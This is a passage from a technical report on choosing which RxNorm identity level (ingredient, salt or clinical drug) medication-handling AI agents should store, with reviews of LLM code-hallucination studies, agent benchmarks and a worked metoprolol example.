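*From Memorization to Generalization* (Pericharla, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi, 2025) tested whether models could match the names of symptoms, cell parts and proteins to their codes. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, was correct for 8.8% of terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO), a catalogue of signs and symptoms, and for 35.6% of terms from the Gene Ontology (GO). The codes in both are arbitrary numbers. Proteins were matched to gene symbols, which often abbreviate the protein's name, and GPT-4o was correct for 95.3% of them.

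Going from code to name was harder. Given an HPO code, GPT-4o produced the right term in only 0.2% of cases. An agent that receives an unfamiliar drug code should therefore not rely on a model's memory to interpret it.

Extra training helped little with arbitrary codes. Pericharla and colleagues trained the smaller Llama 3.1 8B on 200 pairs from each catalogue. It memorized many of the GO training pairs, but its accuracy on new terms improved only for gene symbols. This makes sense because a model can infer something about an unseen symbol from the protein's name, but one arbitrary number doesn't help predict another.

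In *Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers*, Hier, Platt and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025) found that success at matching a term to its code depended mainly on how often the code had been used. They tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B on 18,988 HPO terms and 4,023 GO terms. The models correctly matched fewer than 1 in 200 of the terms that nobody had used to describe a disease or a protein. The length of the term and its position in the hierarchy mattered much less.

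If drug codes behave the same way, a model will probably recall the code for metoprolol more often than the code for metoprolol succinate, because ingredient codes appear in more published lists. A model that recites a few common RxCUIs correctly may therefore do worse on the codes for salts and products.

Newer models still produce codes that don't exist. In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for SNOMED CT codes for phrases in 272 hospital discharge summaries. Without a lookup, 11% to 19% of their codes didn't exist in the current US edition. When each distinct code was counted only once, the share was 19% to 55%. The study covered diagnoses, procedures and similar terms but left out drugs.

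Invented codes were slightly more common for specific concepts than for general ones. The correlation was 0.09, so specificity explained less than 1% of the variation. This is consistent with the concern about salts, but the correlation is too weak to predict how a model would handle any particular drug.

The last digit of a SNOMED CT code is a check digit calculated from the others, and in most settings it was wrong in more than 99% of the malformed codes. RxCUIs have no check digit, so software has to look each one up to check it. A lookup would also catch codes that were once valid but are now inactive, which made up about 4% to 5% of the different codes in the tests without retrieval.

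Giving the models a list of five retrieved codes almost stopped them from inventing codes. GPT-5.2 invented none, and each Claude model invented one. But the models found only 23% to 25% of the codes in the answer key. A model can't choose the right code if it isn't among the five, and a drug with many salts, strengths and release forms could easily have more than five plausible entries.

Born and colleagues work for Emtelligent, which sells a competing product, and they used that product to help prepare the answer key. They acknowledge that this favors their product. The bias affects the figures for correct codes but not the count of invented codes, because anyone can check whether a code exists.

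Combining a model with a lookup can help, even though one kind of retrieval gave poor results. In *Generalizable and scalable multistage biomedical concept normalization leveraging large language models*, Dobbins (2025) had two older models suggest synonyms for disease names and then reject unsuitable matches. This raised the F1 of four existing normalizers by 7 to 22 percentage points. RxMap shows a similar benefit for drugs.

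### Missing release forms in GPT-4o's orders

Henry and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o could supply a drug's strengths and dose forms from memory. In the summer of 2025, they gave it 290 drug names, one at a time, and asked for every formulation sold in the United States. They compared the answers with a commercial drug reference.

GPT-4o produced a complete and correct list of formulations for 138 drugs, or 47.6% (the abstract gives 49%). On average, it left out 1.23 formulations per drug and invented 1.14. It averaged 0.79 errors for drugs with fewer than five formulations and 6.08 for those with more than ten, where choosing the right product takes the most care.

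Henry and colleagues also report an overall accuracy of 65.6%, which seems too low. GPT-4o listed 2,057 formulations, of which 330 didn't exist, so about 1,727 were correct, or roughly 83% of the 2,088 real ones. The paper counts only 1,369 as correct because it also subtracts the 358 real formulations the model missed, which were never among the 2,057.

In another test, GPT-4o wrote an order for each of 38 drugs from the generic name alone. Two pharmacists found drug errors in six of the orders, and two of those errors involved the release form. One order was "Bupropion 150 mg PO BID", which means 150 mg by mouth twice a day. The pharmacists interpreted this as the immediate-release tablet, which doesn't come in that strength. The order would have been correct for the sustained-release tablet. The other order was for diltiazem, a heart and blood-pressure drug, at 60 mg twice a day. That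 suits the 12-hour extended-release form, but patients take the immediate-release form four times a day.

In both cases, the model may have selected the right product but omitted the words that identify it. The template in the instructions had fields for the drug, dose, amount, route and frequency, but no separate field for the release form. A template that lacks a necessary field can cause this error with any model, though a newer model might do better.

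### What agent benchmarks score

MedAgentBench, a 2025 benchmark of 300 tasks, tests agents that read simulated medical records and create orders through FHIR, a standard for exchanging health data. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) explains that the benchmark never sends the agent's order to the record server. During the run, it checks only that the order is readable as data and then tells the agent that the order succeeded. An agent that ordered the wrong salt would get the same confirmation as one that ordered the right salt.

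The scoring afterward is stricter. According to *GRASP* (2026), which uses MedAgentBench to test a method for improving agents, an order has to match an expected record. This match would catch a wrong salt only if the expected record specifies the salt and the task lets the agent choose it. Medication orders are also only part of the benchmark. Five of its ten task types can require the agent to write something, and two of those five only record an observation or request a service.

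*RxEval* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests prescribing with 1,547 multiple-choice questions based on hospital records. Each option lists a drug, dose and route, using the original drug names from the records. This is a clear improvement over earlier tests that used broad drug classes. Those tests could count heparin and enoxaparin as the same answer, although the two drugs carry different risks for patients with severe kidney disease.

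Of the 16 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest F1, at 77.1%. GPT-5 chose exactly the right set of drugs most often, in 48.7% of questions, although the abstract gives Gemini's 46.1% as the best result. These scores mainly measure clinical reasoning. To create wrong options, Chen and colleagues had a model change one step in the reasoning behind a correct prescription, for example by ignoring a penicillin allergy. They didn't design options that differ only in salt or release form.

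The multiple-choice format also removes the step in which an agent would drop the salt from a drug's name. Chen and colleagues chose the format partly because drug names vary so much across abbreviations and formulations that free-text answers are hard to score. An agent in a clinic has to handle that variation. Chen and colleagues give "metoprolol versus carvedilol" as an example of two acceptable treatments for heart failure. They don't name a salt, although metoprolol succinate is the only metoprolol salt the FDA has approved for that use.

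*PhysicianBench* (2026) comes closer to clinical work, because agents create medication orders in a working record system. The tools it describes let an agent search the patient's record, place orders and write files, but they don't include a lookup in RxNorm or another drug terminology. A high score on such a benchmark would be evidence about how well agents choose between salts only if some tasks offered two salts of the same drug and accepted just one.

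## A procedure for keeping the right level in an agent

No published benchmark appears to test which identity level an agent should store, so a developer has to compare the options on particular inputs. Two inputs separate the main policies: "metoprolol 50 mg daily", which leaves out the salt, and "metoprolol succinate ER 50 mg tablet", which includes it. (ER stands for extended release.)

In RxNorm, metoprolol has the code 6918 and metoprolol succinate has 221124. NDCList gives the code 866514 for the ordinary 50 mg tartrate tablet on its *Metoprolol Tartrate* page, and 866436 for the succinate tablet on its *Metoprolol succinate 50 mg 24HR Extended Release Oral Tablet* page.

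| Policy | Code for "metoprolol 50 mg daily" | Code for "metoprolol succinate ER 50 mg tablet" |
|---|---|---|
| Always the ingredient (IN) | 6918 | 6918, without the salt, strength or release form |
| Always the precise ingredient (PIN) | A guess between two salts | 221124, without the strength or release form |
| Always the clinical drug (SCD) | A guess among several products | 866436 |
| The most specific code that the text supports | 6918 | 866436 |

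### The case for each policy

An agent that always stores the ingredient can code almost any input, because patients can often name a drug even when they remember nothing else about the tablet. It also can't add false detail the way Aioli did when it coded dosage information that wasn't in the reports. But if the input is "metoprolol succinate ER 50 mg tablet", the agent can't write a renewal from what it stored, because the ingredient code, 6918, fits both metoprolol salts.

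Always storing the precise ingredient keeps the salts apart, and software needs only one link to get from the salt to the ingredient. The code also stays valid when a company withdraws a particular strength. But if the text gives only "metoprolol 50 mg daily", the agent has to invent a salt. Most RxNorm ingredients have no precise ingredient, so for those drugs the agent has nothing to store.

Some databases, such as the OMOP Common Data Model, also don't accept precise ingredients as standard drug codes. A post in *Translating non-standard Brand Names into standard ones*, a thread on the OHDSI research community's forum, lists the levels that OMOP's drug records accept. They include ingredients and several kinds of product, but not precise ingredients.

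The clinical drug is the best single level for orders, because a pharmacist needs it and a program can usually derive the ingredient, the salt and the basis of strength from it. It doesn't work for a statement like "I take metoprolol", where the agent would have to invent a strength and a dose form. It can also lose a detail that the writer gave. For example, "Amlodipine mesylate 5 mg tablet" becomes "amlodipine 5 MG Oral Tablet", because RxNorm leaves the salt out of that name.

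Storing the most specific code the text supports avoids both kinds of error in these examples. Software can move up from a salt to its parent but not back down, so one stored code can serve every task for which the text had enough detail.

This policy fails when the agent misjudges what the text supports. For example, "metoprolol ER 50 mg" means the succinate in a US pharmacy, but some other countries have sold slow-release tablets of the tartrate, so a traveler who uses the same words could mean either salt.

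The procedure also produces a database with mixed levels. Suppose that 100 patients in a clinic take metoprolol succinate, but only 60 of their records name the salt. A search for metoprolol succinate (221124) and the products below it will find only those 60 patients. The researcher has to count patients recorded only under metoprolol (6918) separately, as "salt unknown", and not as patients who take something else.

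### The procedure in eight steps

"Supports" needs an exact meaning before software can apply it. Let *P*(*t*) be the set of products on the agent's product list that fit the text *t*, and let *P*(*c*) be the set of products that the code *c* covers. The text supports the code if

*P*(*t*) ⊆ *P*(*c*).

A code is supported if every product that the writer could have meant falls under it. The agent chooses a supported code with no narrower supported code beneath it.

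Sometimes two codes qualify, because RxNorm's levels don't form a single scale. For example, "escitalopram oxalate tablets", with no strength, supports both the code for the salt and the code for escitalopram oral tablets. RxNorm has no code that combines the two, so the agent should store both.

The whole procedure has eight steps:

1. Store the original words, with their source and date.
2. Search the terminology at every level and list the ingredients, salts and products that could match.
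3. Choose the most specific code that the text supports.
4. Store the code with its term type and the RxNorm release it came from.
5. Find the basis of strength before doing any arithmetic.
6. For an allergy or interaction check, follow the links up to the ingredient and leave the stored code unchanged.
7. Add a more specific code only when new evidence supports it, such as a label or a pharmacy record.
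8. If the remaining candidates would lead to different actions, look for more evidence, then ask somebody, and stop if nobody can answer.

The last step applies the merging test to a single patient, *p*, instead of to every patient. The agent can continue if *d*(*r*, *p*) is the same for every *r* in *R*, the set of remaining candidates.

No published study appears to have tested the procedure as a whole. The support for its steps is uneven:

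| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Store the original words | Design argument |
| Search at every level | Partly tested: choosing from a retrieved list nearly ended invented codes, but in a study that left out drugs |
| Choose what the text supports | Design argument, consistent with Aioli's errors |
| Store the term type | Follows from RxNorm's design |
| Find the basis of strength | Follows from how labels state strength, but untested in agents |
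| Move up for checks | Tested for matching drug interactions on prescription data |
| Move down only with new evidence | Design argument |
| Ask or stop | Design argument |

The interaction test, by Peters and colleagues, counted warnings and didn't check whether they helped any patient.

### When the salt is missing

A patient asks an agent to renew "metoprolol 50 mg daily". The record changes as follows.

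| Step | What the agent adds to the record |
|---|---|
| Store the words | Text: "metoprolol 50 mg daily"; source: patient's message |
| Search | Candidates: 6918 (IN), 221124 (PIN), 866514 (SCD), 866436 (SCD) and others |
| Choose a code | Code: 6918; salt: not stated |
| Store the term type | Term type: IN; release: June 2026 |
| Find the basis of strength | Amount: 50 mg, as written; basis: unknown |
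| Check interactions | Nothing, because the check uses 6918 |
| Look for new evidence | Second entry: 866436 (SCD); source: pharmacy record |
| Decide whether to ask | Status: ready for the patient to confirm |

The agent can't choose a 50 mg tablet at the start, because "50 mg daily" may be the total for the day. The patient could be taking two 25 mg tartrate tablets (866924) or half of a 100 mg tablet (866511).

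The word "daily" suggests the succinate because it fits that salt's usual schedule. But doctors don't always follow that schedule, and patients don't always describe their own accurately. The agent can use the word to decide what to look up first, but it shouldn't store the succinate on that basis.

An agent can complete some tasks without knowing the salt. An interaction check gives the same result for either salt, and a simple limit check passes because 50 mg a day is far below the usual maximum for both. The agent does need the salt for the renewal, because the two candidates are different tablets with different dosing schedules.

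In this example, the pharmacy record contains one recent prescription, for the extended-release succinate tablet. The agent adds it as a second entry and keeps the first, so a reviewer can see that the salt came from the pharmacy, not the patient. If the pharmacy had records of both salts, or of neither, the agent would have to ask.

A good question is "What is the full drug name on your bottle?", since a patient might answer yes to "Is it metoprolol succinate?" just because the name sounds familiar. If the patient no longer has the bottle, the agent should stop and pass the request to a doctor or pharmacist with a list of the candidates.

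### When the order names the salt

Now a doctor writes "metoprolol succinate ER 50 mg tablet, one tablet daily".

| Step | What the agent adds to the record |
|---|---|
| Store the words | Text: the full order; source: doctor |
| Search | Candidates: 6918 (IN), 221124 (PIN), 866436 (SCD), 866438 (the branded tablet, Toprol-XL) |
| Choose a code | Code: 866436 |
| Store the term type | Term type: SCD; release: June 2026 |
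| Find the basis of strength | RxNorm basis: metoprolol succinate; label: 47.5 mg succinate, equivalent to 50 mg tartrate |
| Check interactions | Nothing, because the agent derives 6918 only for the check |
| Look for new evidence | After dispensing: the National Drug Code of the package |
| Decide whether to ask | Status: no question about the drug's identity |

The order doesn't support the branded code, because a generic tablet also fits its wording. It also omits "24 HR", which is part of the standard name for 866436. RxNorm can have separate entries for an extended-release product with and without the duration, and the National Library of Medicine links them with the relation "has_quantified_form". If every matching tablet on the product list is a 24-hour tablet, the order supports 866436. If not, the agent should store the entry without the duration.

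If an order gives just "metoprolol succinate 50 mg daily", the agent should store only 221124, the code for the salt, because the order doesn't specify a product. The 50 mg could be two 25 mg tablets, and the US market has also had an extended-release capsule of the same salt.

For the interaction check, the agent follows the links from the tablet to the salt and then to the ingredient:

866436 → 221124 → 6918.

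It uses 6918 for the comparison and then discards it.

The agent should do arithmetic with the amounts on the label, which the public drug database DrugCentral republishes. RxNorm's names can be less reliable. For example, NDCList's *Toprol XL 50 mg 24HR Extended Release Oral Tablet* page lists a synonym for the branded tablet giving 49.5 mg of the succinate as "equivalent to 500 MG metoprolol tartrate".

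This looks like a typing error, but an agent that used the synonym to switch a patient to the tartrate would calculate ten times the right dose. Comparing the ratios catches it:

label: 47.5 / 50 = 0.95

synonym: 49.5 / 500 ≈ 0.10.

The ratio between two salts of the same drug shouldn't depend on which name the agent retrieved, so a mismatch this large is a reason to stop.

### Systems in which the level is a setting

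Researchers have built databases that store related substances separately and merge them only on request. Open PHACTS, a public-private project, combined many databases for drug discovery. *Scientific Lenses to Support Multiple Views over Linked Chemistry Data* (Batchelor, Brenninkmeijer and colleagues, 2014) describes how the project let users choose what counts as the same chemical.

The main example is the cancer drug Gleevec, which contains imatinib mesylate. The ChemSpider database's entry named "gleevec" has the structure of the mesylate salt, but DrugBank's entry for Gleevec has the structure of imatinib alone. A scientist who studies the drug's medical effects would want to combine the two entries, while one who studies how the powder behaves would keep them apart.

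Open PHACTS stored a reason with each set of links between two databases, such as "same InChI key" or "has part". A lens is a list of the reasons that count as equivalence for a particular purpose. A user sends an identifier and the name of a lens, and the lookup returns only the links whose reasons are on the list. For an identifier *x* and a lens *L*,

result = {*y* : *x* and *y* have a link with reason *j*, and *j* ∈ *L*}.

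The links themselves never change. Software can also combine a link from A to B with one from B to C, but only if both have the same reason. This rule stops the program from treating A and C as identical when A and B share a structure but B and C share only an ingredient. The project started with about 14 million links, and the deployed service had 51 million after software added the combined ones.

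Batchelor and colleagues tested two lenses. The default lens matches chemicals with the same structure code, or entries that the databases already treat as equivalent. The "ChemistryCounterpart" lens also matches different salts, stereoisomers, charges and isotopes, and the parts of a mixture. A search for biological pathways involving aflatoxin B1, a mold toxin, found none with the default lens and five with the broader one.

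The broader lens would be a poor choice for medication records because it ignores stereochemistry. It would presumably merge citalopram with escitalopram, which RxNorm keeps separate. A medication agent would need a lens that merges only salts. Batchelor and colleagues considered separate lenses of this kind and thought them technically easy to add, but found that explaining a lens to users took considerable effort.

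Two pharmacology researchers checked both lenses on 22 chemicals and found that they worked as expected. Only three of the chemicals were salts, too few to estimate how often the salt links are wrong. Batchelor and colleagues also cite more than 2 million hits a month as assurance, but heavy use doesn't show that the links are right.

Node Normalizer, a newer system, offers a simpler choice. It is part of the NCATS Translator, which connects biomedical databases to answer research questions. Morris, Vaidya and colleagues (2026) explain in *The "I" in FAIR* that a program called Babel first groups the identifiers that different databases use for the same thing. Babel has built more than 423 million groups, each with one preferred identifier.

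Babel also produces separate lists of groups that are closely related but not identical. Merging these groups is called conflation. The drug and chemical list joins each product that has a single active ingredient to the chemical for that ingredient, using links from RxNorm and from the UMLS, a larger collection of medical vocabularies. Node Normalizer keeps this list in its own table, and users can turn conflation on to get the merged group or off to get the product and the chemical separately.

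The option would help an agent search for research on a drug, but it would be wrong to use in an order because it treats a substance and a tablet as the same. It also isn't designed specifically for salts, so a developer who wants to merge metoprolol succinate with metoprolol should test that pair first.

Merging on request seems fast enough for practical use. In one week of June 2025, a Node Normalizer server handled 19,043 requests, averaging about 0.35 seconds each, and some contained thousands of identifiers. There is less evidence that the merges are correct. Morris and colleagues report that grouping identifiers raised the number of database pairs with at least one shared entry from 138 to 267, but this result covers Babel as a whole and doesn't show whether the new matches are right.

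Conflation can also miss pairs. TranslatorSRI's public *Issues* page includes an April 2024 report that the option did not properly merge levothyroxine, a common thyroid medicine usually supplied as a sodium salt. An agent that relied on conflation for an interaction check could miss a warning, so developers should test the upward links for the drugs their patients take.

### Objections to keeping specific codes

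A language model told to find the most specific code may supply a salt when the text names none. One safeguard is to make the model copy the words that support each detail of the code, such as the salt, strength and release form. Ordinary software can then check that those words occur in the original text. A model that chose 221124 (metoprolol succinate) for "metoprolol 50 mg daily" would have no words to copy for the succinate. A brand name can count as support if RxNorm links the brand to the salt.

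This check can't catch every mistake. For example, the model could copy "50 mg" as the tablet strength when the patient meant the total daily dose. Nobody appears to have measured how many invented salts the check would prevent.

A missing precise ingredient causes less trouble if the record shows why the field is empty. An agent should store "none in RxNorm" for potassium chloride, because the ingredient code is already complete. It should store "not stated" for "penicillin G", because the writer left out the salt. Only the omission calls for more evidence. If the writer named a form that RxNorm doesn't cover, such as a particular hydrate, the agent can keep the writer's words and add a UNII.

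Too many questions could make the agent useless, since people who see constant prompts start to answer without reading. The agent therefore searches pharmacy records first and asks only if the answer would change what it does. A missing salt rarely matters to the dose for amlodipine, but it nearly always does for penicillin G.

A developer might still prefer to accept some risk. Let *q* be the cost of a question, *p* the chance that the agent's best guess is wrong, and *L* the harm if it acts on a wrong guess. The agent would then ask only if

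*p* × *L* > *q*.

This is reasonable in principle, but *p* and *L* are hard to estimate because most salt mix-ups have no reliable error rates. It is safer to start by asking whenever the actions differ. A clinic could then relax the rule for particular drugs once it has counted its own errors.

Specific codes also go out of date more often. When the National Library of Medicine finds that two RxCUIs have the same meaning, it retires one and moves its information to the other. Software can follow that change automatically. In rare cases the library splits a code, and the old code alone doesn't show which new one applies, but an agent that has stored the original words can code them again.

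The National Library of Medicine's cumulative history file tracks changes only to products and packs. Another file covers changes at every level but lists only those since the previous release, so an agent that skips a month can miss a change to an ingredient or a salt. The library's *PUBLICATIONS & PRESENTATIONS* page lists a 2017 presentation by its researchers on a concept history service. If the agent stores the release date with each code, it can search for later changes from that date.

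Products from other countries are the hardest case, because the same words can justify different codes in different countries. In the British medicines dictionary, NHSBSA lists "Metoprolol 50mg tablets" without a salt in the name, but gives metoprolol tartrate as the ingredient. If the agent knows the words come from a British prescription for this product, it has evidence for the tartrate that an American patient's message wouldn't provide. The record therefore needs a field for the country.

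The agent should also keep the foreign code unchanged. The British code for this product changed on October 27, 2023, according to OpenPrescribing, which lists the previous code next to the current one. An agent that had replaced the British code with an RxNorm code and deleted the original couldn't use that listing to match older records.

Translation in the other direction can fail even when both terminologies have the right product. Nikiema and Bodenreider expected that some pairs of RxNorm and SNOMED CT drugs wouldn't match automatically because the two systems use different substances as the basis of strength. The 50 mg extended-release metoprolol tablet appears to be an example, because its strength refers to the succinate in RxNorm and to the tartrate in SNOMED CT.
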